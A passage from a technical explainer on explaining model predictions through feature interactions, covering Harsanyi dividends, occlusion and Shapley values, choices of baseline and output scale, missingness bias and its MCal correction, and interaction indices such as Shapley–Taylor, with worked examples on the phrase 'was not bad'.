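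Schnake and colleagues give such a list for a real sentiment model and the phrase "not very good". Two of the seven terms stand out, one for all three words and one for "not" and "good". They obtained these terms by tracing relevance through the network's layers instead of hiding words. They proved that the two approaches are consistent by showing that applying the dividend formula to the traced relevance of each group of words gives exactly these terms.

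### Positive and negative dividends

Researchers usually read a positive dividend as *synergy*, meaning that the features achieve more together than separately, and a negative one as *redundancy*. This reading works when higher scores are good and every feature raises the score, but it fails easily otherwise. Suppose a sentiment model gives "awful" −3, "terrible" −3 and the two together −3. The second word adds nothing, so the words are redundant, but their dividend is −3 + 3 + 3 = 3. "Not" and "bad" also have negative individual scores and a positive dividend, but because "not" reverses "bad". Only the joint scores distinguish the two cases, since "awful, terrible" stays at −3 while "not bad" rises to 2.

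For groups of three or more features, the sign of the dividend doesn't always show whether the features are redundant. If a model outputs 1 when any of three features is present, the features are fully redundant, but the dividend is 1 for each feature, −1 for each pair and 1 for the triple. The triple's dividend is positive because the single-feature dividends sum to 3, the pair dividends sum to −3, and all the dividends together must equal the model's output of 1.

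With some value functions, the sign of a dividend can also depend on the data and not just the model. Fumagalli and colleagues studied a model of California house prices using a global value function, the variance of the model's predictions when it is given only the features in *S*. They found a negative dividend for latitude and longitude, which they interpreted as redundancy. They also proved that when features are independent, each dividend of this value function is a variance and so cannot be negative. The negative sign must therefore come from dependence between features in the housing data.

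### How single-feature scores combine the dividends

Dividends also explain why occlusion and Shapley values disagree. The score of the complete input, *v(N)*, is the sum of all the dividends. The score without feature *i* is the sum of the dividends of groups that do not contain *i*. The occlusion score is the difference between them:

$$o_i = \sum_{T \ni i} m(T)$$

In each of the orders that the Shapley value averages over, the dividend of a group *T* enters the score when the last member of *T* appears, and that member gets all of it. In the order "not, was, bad", for example, "bad" comes last and collects −3, 6 and 1, which gives the 4 in the earlier table of orders. Over all orders, each member of *T* comes last equally often, so each gets an equal share:

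$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

According to Dehez, it was Harsanyi who showed this. Both formulas reproduce the scores of the three-word phrase:

| Word | Nonzero dividends that include it | Occlusion score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| not | −1, 6, 1 | 6 | −1 + 6/2 + 1/3 = 7/3 |
| bad | −3, 6, 1 | 4 | −3 + 6/2 + 1/3 = 1/3 |

The occlusion total of 11 counts the pair's dividend twice and the triple's three times: −4 + 12 + 3.

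A word's score on its own includes none of its joint effects with other words, its Shapley value includes a share of them, and its occlusion score includes all of them. Comparing the three can therefore show that a feature interacts with others, but not which ones. Fumagalli and colleagues made this comparison for a real sentiment model and the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". "But" had a negative effect on its own, but a positive Shapley value and occlusion score. Scores for pairs of words then showed that "but" interacted with "bad" and with "enjoyable", with strong positive values for both pairs. In the California data, median income had almost no effect on its own but a strong one through its interactions, particularly with latitude and longitude.

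Belahcen and Mussard (2026) dispute the equal split in *Aumann-SHAP*. They consider a loan applicant whose score improves when both the applicant's checking account and credit history change. If the joint effect begins only once the account has changed, they argue, the account should be assigned more than half of it. Their method moves each feature from its old value to its new one in small steps and assigns each step the change it causes. On a German credit dataset, this altered the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases. The objection doesn't apply to words, which an investigator can only keep or hide, because the method returns the equal split when each feature changes in a single step.

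### Interaction in the presence of other features

A dividend measures what a group does when everything else is hidden. In a 300-word review, the dividend of "not" and "bad" depends on the model's output for a text with 298 words missing, which may say little about how the model reads the review. The *discrete derivative* measures the same interaction while another set of features, *T*, stays in place:

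$$\Delta_S(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L)$$

*S* and *T* must not overlap. If *T* is empty, the result is the Harsanyi dividend of *S*. If *S* is a single feature, the result is the change in score from adding that feature to *T*. In general, the result equals the dividend of *S* plus the dividends of every larger group made by adding features from *T* to *S*.

When "was" is present, the interaction of "not" and "bad" is 3 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 7. This is the pair's dividend, 6, plus the triple's, 1. The dividend of three features measures how much the third one changes the interaction of the other two. Two features with a dividend of 0 can still interact when another feature is present. "Was" and "not" have a dividend of 0, but their interaction is 1 when "bad" is present.

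When *T* contains all the other features, every masked input stays close to the real one. The drawback is that the result sums the dividends of all feature sets that contain the group, however large those sets are. For pairs, Schnake and colleagues give a shortcut, which is adding the two occlusion scores and subtracting the drop from hiding both features. For "not" and "bad" this is 6 + 4 − 3 = 7. Interaction indices, which summarise dividends as scores for small groups, often average the discrete derivative over many choices of *T*.

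### PredDiff's interaction measure

Blücher and colleagues extended PredDiff to interactions by starting from the complete input. For two groups of features, *Y* and *Z*, such as two patches of an image, PredDiff splits the change in prediction from hiding both into the change from hiding *Y* alone, the change from hiding *Z* alone, and a remainder called the *raw joint effect*. In the example of "not" and "bad", hiding both lowers the score by 3, hiding only "not" lowers it by 6, and hiding only "bad" lowers it by 4, so the raw joint effect is 3 − 6 − 4 = −7.

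This is the discrete derivative with the opposite sign. Blücher and colleagues therefore also define a *shielded* version, which measures each group's own effect with the other group already hidden. "Not" then has an effect of −1, "bad" has −3, and the joint effect is 7. In both versions, the effects add up to the same drop of 3. The shielded version is easier to understand here because both words have negative effects on their own and a strong positive effect together.

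PredDiff draws its replacements from data. With a classifier, drawing replacements for *Y* and *Z* together can make a statistical link between them appear as an interaction even when the classifier has none. Blücher and colleagues avoid this by drawing two pairs of replacements and combining each *Y* with the *Z* from the other pair. This makes some inputs slightly implausible, which they consider a minor issue. The method needs only a fixed number of model runs for each chosen *Y* and *Z*, so they could apply it to an image classifier. They also found qualitative agreement with the Shapley interaction index.

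### The same expansion in chemistry

Computational chemists use the same sum, under the name *many-body expansion*, to approximate the energy of systems too large to calculate directly. They divide the system into fragments, such as single water molecules, and add up the fragments' energies and interactions. *Hierarchical Truncations for Many-Body Expansion Potentials* gives the interaction of two fragments as

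$$\Delta E_{IJ} = E_{IJ} - E_I - E_J$$

and obtains the interaction of three by subtracting all the single energies and pair interactions from the energy of the trio. These are Harsanyi dividends, with energy as the score and a value of zero for the empty set.

Chemists calculate the parts because they cannot feasibly calculate the total directly, and they usually stop after pairs or triples. An investigator explaining a model has the opposite aim, to find the parts of a prediction already obtained from one run. *Scaling Local Solvers with the Many-Body Expansion* (2026), which applies the method to optimisation problems, notes that an expansion stopped at order *r* is exact if no term involves more than *r* fragments. The same holds for a machine-learning model whose dividends above order *r* are all zero.

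Chemists have also had to decide which groups to skip. *Delocalization error poisons the density-functional many-body expansion* warns that keeping only fragments close to one another can miss important groups. In tests on a fluoride ion surrounded by 15 water molecules, it instead keeps a group of four if at least three of the four trios inside it interact strongly. The analogy with explanations is limited because two water molecules can exist on their own and have a definite energy, while a review with all but two words hidden is an artificial input, and the model's score for it depends on the baseline.

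### Noise grows with the order

A dividend of order *k* adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs. If each output has independent noise with standard deviation *s*, the variances add up whether the sign is plus or minus, so the standard deviation of the dividend is

$$\sqrt{2^k s^2} = 2^{k/2}\, s$$

If each score has noise *s*, the dividend has noise of 2*s* for a pair, 2.8*s* for a triple and 5.7*s* for a group of five. If the scores in the three-word example had noise of 0.5, the dividend of "not" and "bad" would be 6 with noise of 1, which is clearly different from zero. The dividend of all three words would be 1 with noise of 1.4, which is too noisy to show whether the interaction is real. Twenty features form 15,504 groups of five, so some would have large dividends by chance.

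Noise of this kind arises when the baseline is a random sample from data, or when a language model answers the same prompt differently on different runs. Averaging reduces the noise, but reducing it to *s* for a fifth-order dividend takes 32 runs for each of the 32 masks. A deterministic model with a fixed baseline has no random noise, but if its outputs vary erratically on unnatural inputs, the alternating sum can amplify that variation in much the same way.

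The errors in different dividends are not independent, because the dividends share outputs. If we add up all the dividends inside a coalition, most of the errors cancel and the noise returns to *s*. An occlusion score combines 2ⁿ⁻¹ dividends, but its noise is only 1.4*s*.

This cancellation fails when the higher orders are left out. *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry* describes work by Herbert and co-workers on many-body expansions, where small numerical errors in many interaction energies can accumulate into a substantial error in the total. In an expansion of 20 fragments that stops after pairs, each fragment's energy is added once by itself and subtracted in 19 pairs, so its error is multiplied by 18. If every calculated energy has independent noise of *s*, the total has noise of about 82*s*, although each pair interaction has noise of only 1.7*s*.

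## How the replacement value and the output scale change the result

Before running the model, an investigator chooses what replaces a hidden word and which number to record as the score. Both choices affect the table of scores for "was not bad", and therefore the dividends calculated from it. Changing either choice can create an interaction, remove it or reverse its sign, even though the model and the input stay the same.

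### What each replacement compares

A feature's effect is always relative to some alternative, and the replacement supplies the alternative. These are the ones in common use:

| Replacement | The actual value is compared with | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or black | zero, or a black patch | Zero may be an arbitrary value, and black patches can add edges to an image |
| Mean | an average value | The average may not match any real case |
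| Blur | the same region without fine detail | Large shapes stay visible |
| Inpainting | content that a second model generates to fit the surroundings | The second model can add artifacts of its own |
| Mask token | a marker for a missing word | The model may react to the marker |
| Deletion of a word | a shorter text | The remaining words move and may form a new sentence |
| Marginal samples | values from other cases, whatever the kept features are | Some combinations may be impossible |
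| Conditional samples | values that fit the kept features | These values are hard to estimate |

Deleting "not" from "was not bad" leaves "was bad", an ordinary complaint. Replacing "not" with a mask token shows that a word is missing, and a model may well have learned that the missing word could be "not". The two inputs can get different scores, so the dividends can depend on how words are hidden.

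A zero baseline is often not neutral. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses a person's height, weight and gender. If men are coded as 0, a zero baseline gives a man's gender a score of 0, because replacing it changes nothing. If men are coded as 1, the same man gets −10 for gender, although the two versions of the model make identical predictions. A mean baseline gives the same score under both codings, but it compares the man with someone who is half male and half female. In images, a pixel that matches its replacement can't get any credit, so covering parts of a photograph with black patches can't reveal that a black part matters.

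A zero baseline can also produce physically implausible inputs that make a network's predictions worse. This happened in some cases in *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026), which explained neural networks that predict physical processes such as fluid flow. The paper mostly used zero because it was the easiest baseline to interpret and made different inputs comparable.

An investigator can also choose replacement values to make a particular comparison. If a model predicts a high risk of death for an older man, replacements from the whole population show what distinguishes him from people in general, and his age will probably be prominent. Replacements from other older men show what distinguishes him from his peers.

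### The interaction in a product

A model that multiplies two features, *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, shows exactly how the baseline enters a dividend. Call the replacement values *b*₁ and *b*₂. The model outputs *b*₁*b*₂ with both features hidden, *x*₁*b*₂ with only *x*₁ kept, *b*₁*x*₂ with only *x*₂ kept, and *x*₁*x*₂ for the complete input. The formulas for dividends then give:

$$m(1) = x_1 b_2 - b_1 b_2 = (x_1 - b_1)\,b_2$$

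$$m(2) = b_1 x_2 - b_1 b_2 = b_1\,(x_2 - b_2)$$

$$m(12) = x_1 x_2 - x_1 b_2 - b_1 x_2 + b_1 b_2 = (x_1 - b_1)(x_2 - b_2)$$

If both features equal 1, the model outputs 1. The dividends that add up to this output depend on the baseline:

| Baseline (*b*₁, *b*₂) | Both hidden, *v*(∅) | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
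| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

With a baseline of zero for both features, the output is a pure interaction. With 0.5 for both, it splits into four equal parts. With a baseline of (1, 0), *x*₁ already equals its replacement, so hiding it doesn't change the output, and the full effect is attributed to *x*₂. With a baseline of (0, 2), the interaction is negative, which a researcher might interpret as redundancy.

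All of these results are correct, because the pair dividend measures how the change from *b*₁ to *x*₁ combines with the change from *b*₂ to *x*₂, and a different baseline means different changes. Fumagalli and colleagues show the same dependence on the baseline for a model with separate linear terms and a product term β*x*₁*x*₂. The product contributes β(*x*₁ − *b*₁)(*x*₂ − *b*₂) to the interaction and β*b*₂(*x*₁ − *b*₁) to the effect of *x*₁, so a baseline other than zero moves part of the product into the single-feature effects. A reported interaction strength of 0.25 therefore means little without the baseline.

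Exchanging the input and the baseline also changes the logic of the explanation. Suppose the input to the multiplication is (0, 0) and the baseline is (1, 1). The output is 1 with both features hidden and drops to 0 as soon as either is present, so the dividends are −1 for each feature and 1 for the pair. These are the dividends of an OR with the signs reversed, so the exchange makes a multiplication that looked like an AND look like an OR. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, point out that an OR interaction generally becomes an AND interaction when the kept and hidden states are exchanged, and they use both kinds to describe networks.

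### Learning the baseline

One option is to let the model determine the baseline. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* that the best baseline gives the simplest explanation. It should remove as many existing interactions as possible without creating new ones.

Ren and colleagues use the example function *w*(*x*₁ − 2)(*x*₂ − 3) at the input (3, 4), where the output is *w*. A baseline of (2, 3) makes each factor zero when its feature is hidden, so the explanation is a single interaction of strength *w*, and each feature has a Shapley value of *w*/2. A baseline of (1, 1) gives four terms: a constant of 2*w*, single effects of −4*w* and −3*w*, and an interaction of 6*w*. The Shapley values become −*w* and 0. They proved that for products of this form, *k* wrong baseline values can split one interaction into as many as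 2ᵏ terms.

Suppose a network recognises a bird's head in an image from its forehead, eyes and beak together. If the baseline hides the forehead only by blurring it, some of the joint effect remains, and the explanation wrongly assigns that part to the eyes and beak. Black patches can cause the opposite problem, because several of them may form a black line that the network treats as a new pattern.

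Ren and colleagues compared replacements by the ratio of interactions that remained or newly appeared in masked images, where lower is better. They used handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10):

| Replacement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Among the existing replacements, the mean did best on digits and worst on photographs, so a good result on one kind of image is little reason to expect one on another. The learned baseline did best on both, but this is partly expected because the learning method and the ratio reflect the same idea of a good baseline. The learned baseline also takes a lot of computation.

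A more basic difficulty is that the example has a correct baseline only because each factor becomes zero at a known value, and a real network has no such value. Choosing the baseline that gives the simplest explanation is also not enough. If the baseline were equal to the input, hiding a feature would change nothing, so the explanation would have no interactions and be as simple as possible. A method that learns the baseline must therefore also check that the hidden information is gone, which the ratio measures through the number of interactions that remain.

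### Marginal and conditional samples

Like PredDiff, many methods average the model's output over many replacement values. *Marginal* replacement keeps some features of the input and takes the hidden ones from a random row of the data, even if the two don't fit together. A variant takes each hidden feature from a different row, which also breaks the links among the hidden features. *Conditional* replacement uses only values that are plausible given the kept features. For example, if a person's weight is kept and body mass index is hidden, it averages over the body mass index values that occur at that weight.

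The difference matters when features are correlated. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and that both equal 1 in the input. Someone who knows only that *x*₁ is 1 would then expect *x*₂ to be 0.5. Three simple models have these dividends:

| Model | Replacement | *v*(∅) | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | mean or marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
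| *x*₁ | conditional | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | mean or marginal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | conditional | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| *x*₁*x*₂ | mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *x*₁*x*₂ | marginal | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| *x*₁*x*₂ | conditional | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

With conditional replacement, even a model that only adds its two features has an interaction. Keeping *x*₁ gives an expected output of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, keeping *x*₂ gives the same, and keeping both gives 2, so the interaction is 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1. This dividend is negative because the features are correlated in the data, so each carries information about the other. The first model ignores *x*₂, but *x*₂ still has a dividend of 0.5 because it helps to predict *x*₁. Marginal replacement gives neither result, but the correlation still affects it in the product model because it takes both hidden features from the same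 row, and their average product is 0.5.

Fumagalli and colleagues proved that, for a linear model, marginal replacement gives the same effects as replacing features with their means. They also proved that when features are independent, marginal and conditional replacement agree for any model, and both match the mean baseline if the model consists only of products of distinct features. Sarpong and Commey add that marginal and conditional replacement yield different Shapley values whenever features are dependent. This is slightly too strong, because in the model *x*₁ + *x*₂ above, both features have a Shapley value of 1 under either method, even though the dividends differ.

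Researchers have argued for years about which version to use. Supporters of marginal replacement say that it describes the model's own formula. A feature that the model doesn't use always gets zero, which is what someone debugging the model needs to know. It is also easy to estimate by averaging the model's output over rows of the data. Critics object that it runs the model on impossible cases, such as a very heavy person with a very low body mass index, where the model has had no data to learn from.

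Conditional replacement avoids such cases. Its defenders also find it useful that correlated features share credit. For example, conditional scores can show an auditor whether a model that excludes a protected characteristic relies on it indirectly through other features. Critics reply that it is strange to credit a feature the model never uses, as happened with body mass index in the mortality model.

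Conditional averages are also much harder to compute. In an example from Chen and colleagues, few people in any dataset are exactly 5.879 feet tall, so there may be almost no matching rows to average. Analysts can accept similar heights instead, or assume that the data follow a normal distribution. Chen and colleagues consider two more flexible approaches the most promising. One trains a generative model to produce plausible values for the hidden features, and the other trains a surrogate to predict the original model's output from incomplete inputs. Both are hard to check because the true conditional averages are unknown except in very simple cases.

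Chen and colleagues recommend marginal replacement for questions about how the model computes its output, and conditional replacement for questions about what information its output depends on. Marginal replacement is therefore the better choice for interactions in most cases, since someone who asks whether two features interact usually wants to know about the model.

The choice of replacement rule also affects how people react to an explanation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared Shapley values from eight replacement rules in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. No rule reliably made their decisions more accurate, but the odds that a reviewer reported higher confidence were 58% higher with conditional replacement than with no explanation, and 49% higher with a mean baseline. Reviewers found explanations clearest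 when each hidden feature came from a separate random row, and least clear with a zero baseline.

To produce explanations quickly, the study used a network trained to predict each kind of Shapley value. For the conditional version, the network's top feature matched that of a slower reference method only 63% of the time, compared with 80% for the marginal version and 90% for a zero baseline. The results for conditional replacement may therefore partly reflect estimation errors.

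### Missingness bias

A model that never saw black patches or missing words in training may also respond to them by systematically favouring one class. Researchers call this *missingness bias*. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that an image classifier correctly labelled as containing a tumour. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still fully visible. An explanation computed from such outputs would assign importance to medically irrelevant regions.

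The usual measure compares how often the model predicts each class on clean and on masked inputs. If $p_c$ is the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class *c*, and $p'_c$ is the share of masked inputs, the bias is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between them:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c p'_c \,\ln \frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

If the model labels half of all clean scans "healthy" but 90% of masked ones, the bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The bias is zero if the shares don't change. Because it is calculated only from totals, it would also be zero for a model that wrongly switched equal numbers of scans in both directions.

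In a list of dividends, this kind of bias can look like a high-order interaction. Suppose the sentiment model scored every incomplete version of "was not bad" one point too low because something was missing. The dividends of single words and pairs would stay the same, because the error cancels out. But the dividend of all three words would rise from 1 to 2, and the extra point would have nothing to do with their meaning. With any number of features, a constant penalty for masking adds its full amount to the interaction of all the features.

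One remedy is to retrain the model on masked inputs, and another is to change its architecture so that it can ignore hidden parts. Both require access to the model, and retraining can be expensive. Sridhar and colleagues instead developed *MCal*, which leaves the model alone and corrects its outputs. It takes the model's logits *z*, one for each class, and transforms them:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

The only learned parameters are the matrix *W* and the vector *b*, which total 20 numbers when there are four classes, as in the brain scans. Training uses pairs of clean and masked inputs, and it fits the corrected output on the masked input to the model's own prediction on the clean one. The training problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a false optimum. Training runs took no more than five seconds. Because the bias depends on the fraction of features hidden, Sridhar and colleagues recommend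 a separate correction for each fraction.

They tested MCal on eight medical datasets:

- **Images**: brain scans, chest X-rays and breast tissue, with a vision transformer and black patches.
- **Text**: two sets of medical exam questions, with the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a special string in place of each hidden word.
- **Tables**: intensive-care records, breast cancer measurements and fetal heart recordings, with the decision-tree method XGBoost and mean values.

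On one of the image datasets, MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009, while replacing black with the mean pixel value only reduced it to 0.097. A transformer modified to ignore hidden patches still had a bias of 0.150. On one of the tabular datasets, MCal reduced the bias from 0.102 to 0.00002, while XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values increased it to 0.213. Retraining left a bias of about 0.006 on each of the tabular datasets but only 0.0007 on the brain scans. The corrected classifiers were at least as accurate as the originals, including on clean inputs.

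Surprisingly, such a small correction can compete with retraining a whole model. Much of the advantage seems to come from using a separate correction for each fraction of hidden features, since a single correction for all fractions usually did worse than retraining.

Sridhar and colleagues also found that LIME and SHAP gave better explanations of the corrected brain-scan model. Their test kept only the highest-ranked patches and measured how much of its original confidence the model lost. But MCal's training pushes predictions on masked inputs towards the original prediction, so it could improve results on this test even if the patch ranking didn't change.

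A single correction replaces each dividend of a logit with a weighted sum of the corresponding dividends for all the classes, so it cannot create an interaction if none of the logits has one. Separate corrections for different fractions of hidden features can create one, even if the original model was additive. For example, if the correction adds 0.5 to the score of a two-feature input whenever exactly one feature is hidden, the interaction falls by 1. Sridhar and colleagues tested only single-feature explanations, using a single correction.

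MCal needs the model's logits, which aren't available for some commercial language models. It also corrects only accidental bias, but someone could deliberately build a model that behaves differently on masked inputs in order to hide how it treats real ones.

### Baselines and surrogate accuracy

The baseline can also make interactions easier or harder to estimate. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) builds a surrogate for models that take graphs as input, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The surrogate has the same connections as the input graph and is trained on the model's outputs for a sample of masked inputs. Shapley values and pair interactions are then calculated from the surrogate.

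They tested three baselines for hidden atoms on a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations, using 30 small molecules per baseline. For each baseline, they ran the network on all coalitions to get the exact scores and compared the surrogate's scores with these. The table shows the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores, which is 1 when they are proportional, and the surrogate's R² on coalitions not used to fit it.

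| Baseline | Shapley values | Pair interactions | R² | Spread of masked outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the molecule's atoms | 0.997 | 0.868 | 0.953 | 0.20 |
| All zeros | 0.976 | 0.878 | 0.919 | 0.24 |
| All ones | 0.998 | 0.719 | 0.991 | 6.45 |

Heidari and Rabusseau describe Shapley values as robust to the choice of baseline, but this robustness applies only to how well the surrogate recovers the values. Each row has its own exact scores, so the table doesn't show how much an atom's score changes from one baseline to another. The last column suggests the changes could be large, since the network's outputs varied about 30 times as much with the all-ones baseline as with the other two.

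The all-ones baseline also had the highest R² and the least accurate interactions. A surrogate can predict masked outputs almost perfectly and still get the interactions wrong. If single atoms account for nearly all of the variation, errors in the much smaller interactions barely affect R².

In a second test, on 15 molecules with at most 14 atoms, Heidari and Rabusseau compared replacing an atom's features with deleting the atom and its bonds. The similarity for pair interactions was 0.991 with replacement and 0.886 with deletion, even though the surrogate for deletion was larger. They attribute the difference to how the network passes information along bonds. Deleting an atom cuts the paths through it, so the output changes less smoothly from one coalition to the next.

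### Logits, probabilities and decisions

Even with a fixed baseline, interactions depend on the scale of the output. Suppose a classifier has a logit of −4 when both features are hidden, −2 when it sees either one, and 0 when it sees both. Each feature adds 2, and there is no interaction. Converting the same four outputs to probabilities, or to the logarithms of those probabilities, changes this:

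| Output | Neither | *x*₁ only | *x*₂ only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.28 |
| Log-probability | −4.018 | −2.127 | −2.127 | −0.693 | −0.46 |

The features are additive on the first scale, synergistic on the second and redundant on the third. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a given increase in the logit changes the probability less near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. Adding one feature raises the probability by 0.10, and then adding the other raises it by 0.38. If the logits were 0, 2, 2 and 4 instead, each feature would still add 2 to the logit, but the probability would be close to its upper limit with both features present, and the interaction in probability would be −0.28.

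Multiplying every output by a constant rescales the interactions, and adding a constant leaves them unchanged. Only a nonlinear conversion, like the one from logits to probabilities, can create or remove them. Logits are suited to studying how the model combines evidence, and probabilities are better when someone will act on the probability itself. Log-probabilities are convenient for generated text because the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts. RISE averages probabilities and PredDiff compares their logarithms, so the two methods could produce different interactions even with identical masks and replacements.

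The most extreme conversion is to a yes-or-no decision. Stiller and colleagues explained the predicted value at one point of a physical system, and then explained an output that was 1 if this value was closer to the prediction for the complete input than to the prediction for the baseline, and 0 otherwise. They divided the input into 64 regions and measured how well adding up Shapley values from KernelSHAP predicted the masked outputs, using an R² that weights coalitions by the Shapley kernel. In two systems, these sums predicted the value well but the decision much less well. The median R² fell from 0.957 for the value to 0.764 for the decision for a one-dimensional flow equation, and from 0.923 to 0.789 for air flowing around a cylinder. For shallow water waves, where the sums already predicted the value poorly, it only fell from 0.550 to 0.525.

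## Summarising interactions up to a chosen order

An input with 20 features has about a million dividends, far too many to read. An *interaction index* shortens the list by scoring only the groups up to a maximum order, usually two or three, that the investigator picks. With 20 features and a maximum order of two, the index gives 20 scores for single features and 190 for pairs.

shapiq's *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, a guide to a software package for these calculations, shows what the extra order adds. It explains the predicted price of a house near San Francisco, $454,000. At order one, longitude and latitude both raise the price. At order two, longitude keeps a high score of its own, but latitude's score vanishes and a score for the pair takes its place. Each further order adds detail, but *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) warns that the growing number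 of terms also makes the explanation harder to interpret.

The difficulty is what to do with the dividends above the chosen order. "Was not bad" has a dividend of 1 for all three words together, and a summary of order two has no entry for it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that the indices based on game theory differ in how they distribute such dividends. Every index below gives a group *S* a weighted sum of the dividends of all groups *T* that contain it:

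$$I(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} q(S,T)\, m(T)$$

The weight *q* is the share of *T*'s dividend that goes to *S*. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses this shared form to calculate up to ten indices with one algorithm.

For single features, only one rule satisfies the four Shapley axioms. The axioms extend naturally to groups. Efficiency, for example, then requires the scores of all groups up to the maximum order to add up to *v(N)* − *v*(∅). But from order two on, many rules satisfy all four axioms, so each index needs an additional requirement, and some indices do not satisfy efficiency.

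### The Shapley interaction index

Guillermo Owen proposed the first index for pairs in 1972, and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended it to larger groups in 1999, according to Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*. The *Shapley interaction index* treats the group as a single unit, adds it and the other features in random order, and averages the group's interaction in the presence of whatever came before. "Was" comes before the unit "not, bad" in half of the orders. The two words have an interaction of 6 without "was" and 7 with it, so their score is 6.5. In terms of dividends:

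$$I_{\text{SII}}(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{m(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}$$

Its distinguishing requirement is the *recursive axiom*, under which a pair's score must equal the first feature's Shapley value when the second is always present, minus the first feature's Shapley value when the second is always hidden. With "bad" always present, adding "not" raises the score by 5 without "was" and by 6 with it, or 5.5 on average. With "bad" hidden, adding "not" lowers the score by 1. The difference is again 6.5.

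This index fails efficiency. Its scores for single features are the ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to 3, the score of the phrase, and its pair scores add another 7.5. The excess can be much larger. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) gives the example of a model that multiplies *n* features together. The model outputs 1 when all the features are present, but the pair scores add up to *n*/2, which is 10 for 20 features.

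### Making the scores add up

A simple fix is to subtract half of each pair score from the individual scores of both its members. Lundberg and colleagues did this for pairs in 2020, and Bordt and von Luxburg extended it to any order in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022). They named the result *n-Shapley values*, and other authors call it *k-SII*. At order two, "bad" gets 1/3 − (6.5 + 0.5)/2 = −19/6, or about −3.17. "Not" gets −7/6 and "was" gets −1/6. These scores and the pair scores now add up to 3.

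For higher orders, groups of the maximum size *k* get their Shapley interaction score, and every smaller group gets a correction to its previous score:

$$\Phi^{k}(S) = \Phi^{k-1}(S) + B_{k-|S|} \sum_{|K| = k-|S|} I_{\text{SII}}(S \cup K)$$

The sum runs over sets *K* of features outside *S*. The *B*s are the Bernoulli numbers, starting with *B*₁ = −1/2 and *B*₂ = 1/6, and these coefficients keep the total correct. Raising the maximum order from two to three changes the score of "not, bad" from 6.5 to 6.5 − 1/2 = 6, and the score of "bad" from −19/6 to −19/6 + 1/6 = −3. Both scores now equal the plain dividends. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that this always happens when the maximum order reaches the number of features.

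They also showed that this index and the next two recover a model exactly if it has no interactions above the chosen order. An investigator can therefore raise the order step by step and check whether the scores still change. They found that a random forest that predicted people's income relied on interactions of very high order, so a summary limited to pairs would have had to attribute a lot of the interaction among larger groups to pairs.

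### Shapley–Taylor

Dhamdhere and colleagues did not want large joint effects to leak into the scores of small groups. Their *interaction distribution axiom* says that a dividend above the maximum order may affect only the scores of groups of exactly that order. The *Shapley–Taylor index* of order *k* therefore leaves the smaller groups with their dividends and divides every larger dividend equally among the groups of size *k* inside it:

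$$I_{\text{ST}}(S) = \begin{cases} m(S) & \text{if } |S| < k \\[4pt] \displaystyle\sum_{T \supseteq S} m(T) \Big/ \binom{|T|}{k} & \text{if } |S| = k \end{cases}$$

At order two, the single-word values stay at −3 for "bad", −1 for "not" and 0 for "was". The three pairs share the triple's dividend of 1 equally, so "not, bad" gets 6 + 1/3 = 19/3. The name comes from the Taylor series in calculus, where the low-order terms depend only on the starting point and a remainder collects everything else.

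The clearest argument for this index is the model *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *c*·*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, with all three features present. Shapley–Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair *c*/3, as most people would expect. With k-SII, each pair gets *c*/2 and each feature gets 1 − *c*/6, so a large positive *c* makes the features' own scores negative even though none of them ever lowers the output. (Dhamdhere and colleagues print 1 − *c*/3, but their own formula gives 1 − *c*/6.)

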